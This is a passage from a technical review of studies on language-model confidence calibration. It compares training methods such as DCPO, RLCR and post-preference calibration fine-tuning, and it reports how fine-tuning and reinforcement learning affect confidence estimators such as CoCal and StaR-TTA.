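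In Ma and colleagues' tests, DCPO avoided the loss of accuracy that came with RLCR. On the five mathematics tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

Ni and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to DCPO. Its accuracy was 58.8%, five points below that of the model trained only for correctness, and its calibration was worse than RLCR's (0.139 against 0.105). On factual questions, DCPO's written confidence had an ECE of 0.483 and an AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.354 and 0.666 for RLCR. Both ECEs are worse than the roughly 0.21 that always writing 50% would have given. Separating the rewards may protect accuracy, but there is no evidence that it helps calibration transfer from mathematics to facts. Neither study tests what happens when another training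 stage follows DCPO.

### Calibrating after preference training

If later training can damage calibration, a developer can calibrate the model last. Xiao and colleagues tested this order on four open models that had already been through DPO or RLHF. They trained each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets, using the ordinary supervised loss on the letter of the right answer. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning, although the basic version has no confidence target. It works for the same reason as Xie and colleagues' supervised training, which is that the loss is much higher when a model puts 99% on a wrong option than when it puts 60% on it.

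They then measured ECE on new questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions left out of training. Confidence is again a token probability. The table also includes temperature scaling, the one-number correction described earlier.

| Model | Same datasets: before | After | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
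| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

The improvement carried over to the new questions for all four models, but for two of them, temperature scaling worked at least as well on those questions without retraining the model. ARC-Challenge is also a fairly easy test of transfer, because the training data included science questions in the same format.

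The extra training did not seem to undo the preference training. When GPT-4 compared each model's responses from before and after calibration, it chose the calibrated version between 46% and 62% of the time. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, no model's score changed by more than 0.6 points.

Pushing for higher accuracy made good calibration harder. In a second version, Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. Llama's accuracy on new questions from the training datasets rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the simpler version. Xiao and colleagues describe this as crossing a threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible. That can't be true in general, because a model that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, however accurate it is. The result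 is better read as a limit on the calibration this kind of training can reach.

Xie and colleagues recommend the same order and warn that the choice of training data matters. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the original solutions in GSM8K, its arithmetic accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on the model's own correct solutions instead raised it to 94.6%. Using a model's own answers seems a safer way to add a calibration stage at the end, although neither study shows that the result holds for written confidence.

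### Ordinary fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a model for their own tasks after its developer has trained it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how this affects computed confidence. It fine-tunes six models on English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics, then compares 12 confidence scores before and after. The scores are calculated from token probabilities, agreement between sampled outputs, or both, rather than written by the model.

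After fine-tuning, confidence became worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in the other 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the cases that got worse and 47 of those that improved. Fine-tuning made a large difference in many cases, but not in a predictable direction. Scores based on token probabilities tended to become too high, while scores based on agreement tended to become too low.

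In one example, a model correctly said that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it said that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. One cause seems to be that confidence also reflects how closely an output resembles the fine-tuning data, which has little to do with whether the output is right.

Much of the change may come from the model first learning to do the task. Before fine-tuning, some models only continued the text, so there was no real attempt at the task to assess. When the comparison started after the first pass through the data, ranking still got worse in 110 cases, but only two of those declines were statistically significant. A model that already performs the task might therefore change less. But ranking could still drop sharply between one pass and the next, so developers should recheck confidence after each fine-tuning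 run.

### Estimators for a model that keeps changing

A confidence estimator can become out of date when later training changes the model's activations. Ni and colleagues address this with CoCal, a small network that learns from the answering model throughout reinforcement learning:

1. The model samples several answers to each mathematics problem, and an automatic checker grades them.
2. The grades train the model to answer better, as usual.
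3. CoCal reads the activations behind the same answers and learns to predict the grades.

CoCal trains on mistakes that the model made early in training but rarely makes once finished. For comparison, Ni and colleagues trained an identical network on the same number of answers, all from the finished model. On the mathematics tests, CoCal had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.120 and 0.872 for the other network.

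CoCal also transferred between three stages of the model's training. When it was trained on answers produced up to one stage and used on the model from another, ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 and AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893, so the changes to the model made little difference. CoCal also improved on the confidence of models trained with DCPO at all three stages. With RLCR, it did so clearly only at the first stage, perhaps because RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty, which changes their activations more.

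The advantage was larger when the subject also changed. On the five factual sets, CoCal trained only on mathematics had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.176 for the network trained on the finished model. With right-or-wrong grades as targets, its AUROC was 0.726, compared with 0.667. CoCal was also far better calibrated than the written confidence of either RLCR or DCPO, which learned from the same mathematics problems. This is good evidence that variety in the model's mistakes helps an estimator transfer, even when all the questions come from one subject. However, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that CoCal does not improve the confidence that the model itself writes.

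Estimators fared much worse when reinforcement learning changed how an agent works. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted estimators to Qwen2.5-3B, then applied them to a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning to search for information before answering. The table gives AUROC on NQ, a set of factual questions.

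| Estimator | What it uses | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE, logistic regression | Predictions from intermediate layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| MICE, random forest | Predictions from intermediate layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| HTC | Statistics of the agent's word probabilities | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| CCPS | How easily small changes to activations alter the answer | 0.745 | 0.491 |
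| DACA | Agreement with the pretrained model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
| P(Sufficient) | Whether the agent has enough information to answer | 0.627 | 0.689 |

CCPS, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' method, which transferred well to harder exam questions, fell to chance here. An estimator can evidently work on new questions but not on a changed model. The two methods that depended least on the details of the agent's work held up, although neither had ranked the original model's answers especially well.

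To find the cause, Ren and colleagues restricted the test to questions on which both models had the same search results and gave the same answer, and replaced the trained model's reasoning with the original model's. This recovered 45% and 52% of the remaining loss for the two MICE estimators but only 11% for CCPS. Different reasoning therefore explains part of the loss. The rest may arise because the trained model represents the same text differently internally.

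The size of the collapse also depends on the model. On four other question sets, CCPS had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.49 for the trained Qwen2.5-3B. Its AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.71 for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B after similar training.

When Ren and colleagues kept an agent's work fixed and resampled only its final answer, answers that came up repeatedly were more likely to be right, both before and after reinforcement learning. Their estimator, StaR-TTA, uses this agreement along with the agent's activations and the record of its searches. They first fit it to graded answers from the original model. After reinforcement learning, they adjust its ranking to follow agreement among the trained model's new answers, which doesn't require grades.

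On four question sets, StaR-TTA averaged an AUROC of 0.721 and an ECE of 0.069 after reinforcement learning, while the best existing method averaged an AUROC of about 0.65. The estimator had already reached an AUROC of 0.704 and an ECE of 0.065 before any adjustment, so most of the gain came from including agreement. The adjustment helped most on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, where it raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.672. Adjusting on only two ungraded questions lowered average AUROC to 0.631, while adjusting on 64 raised it to 0.716.
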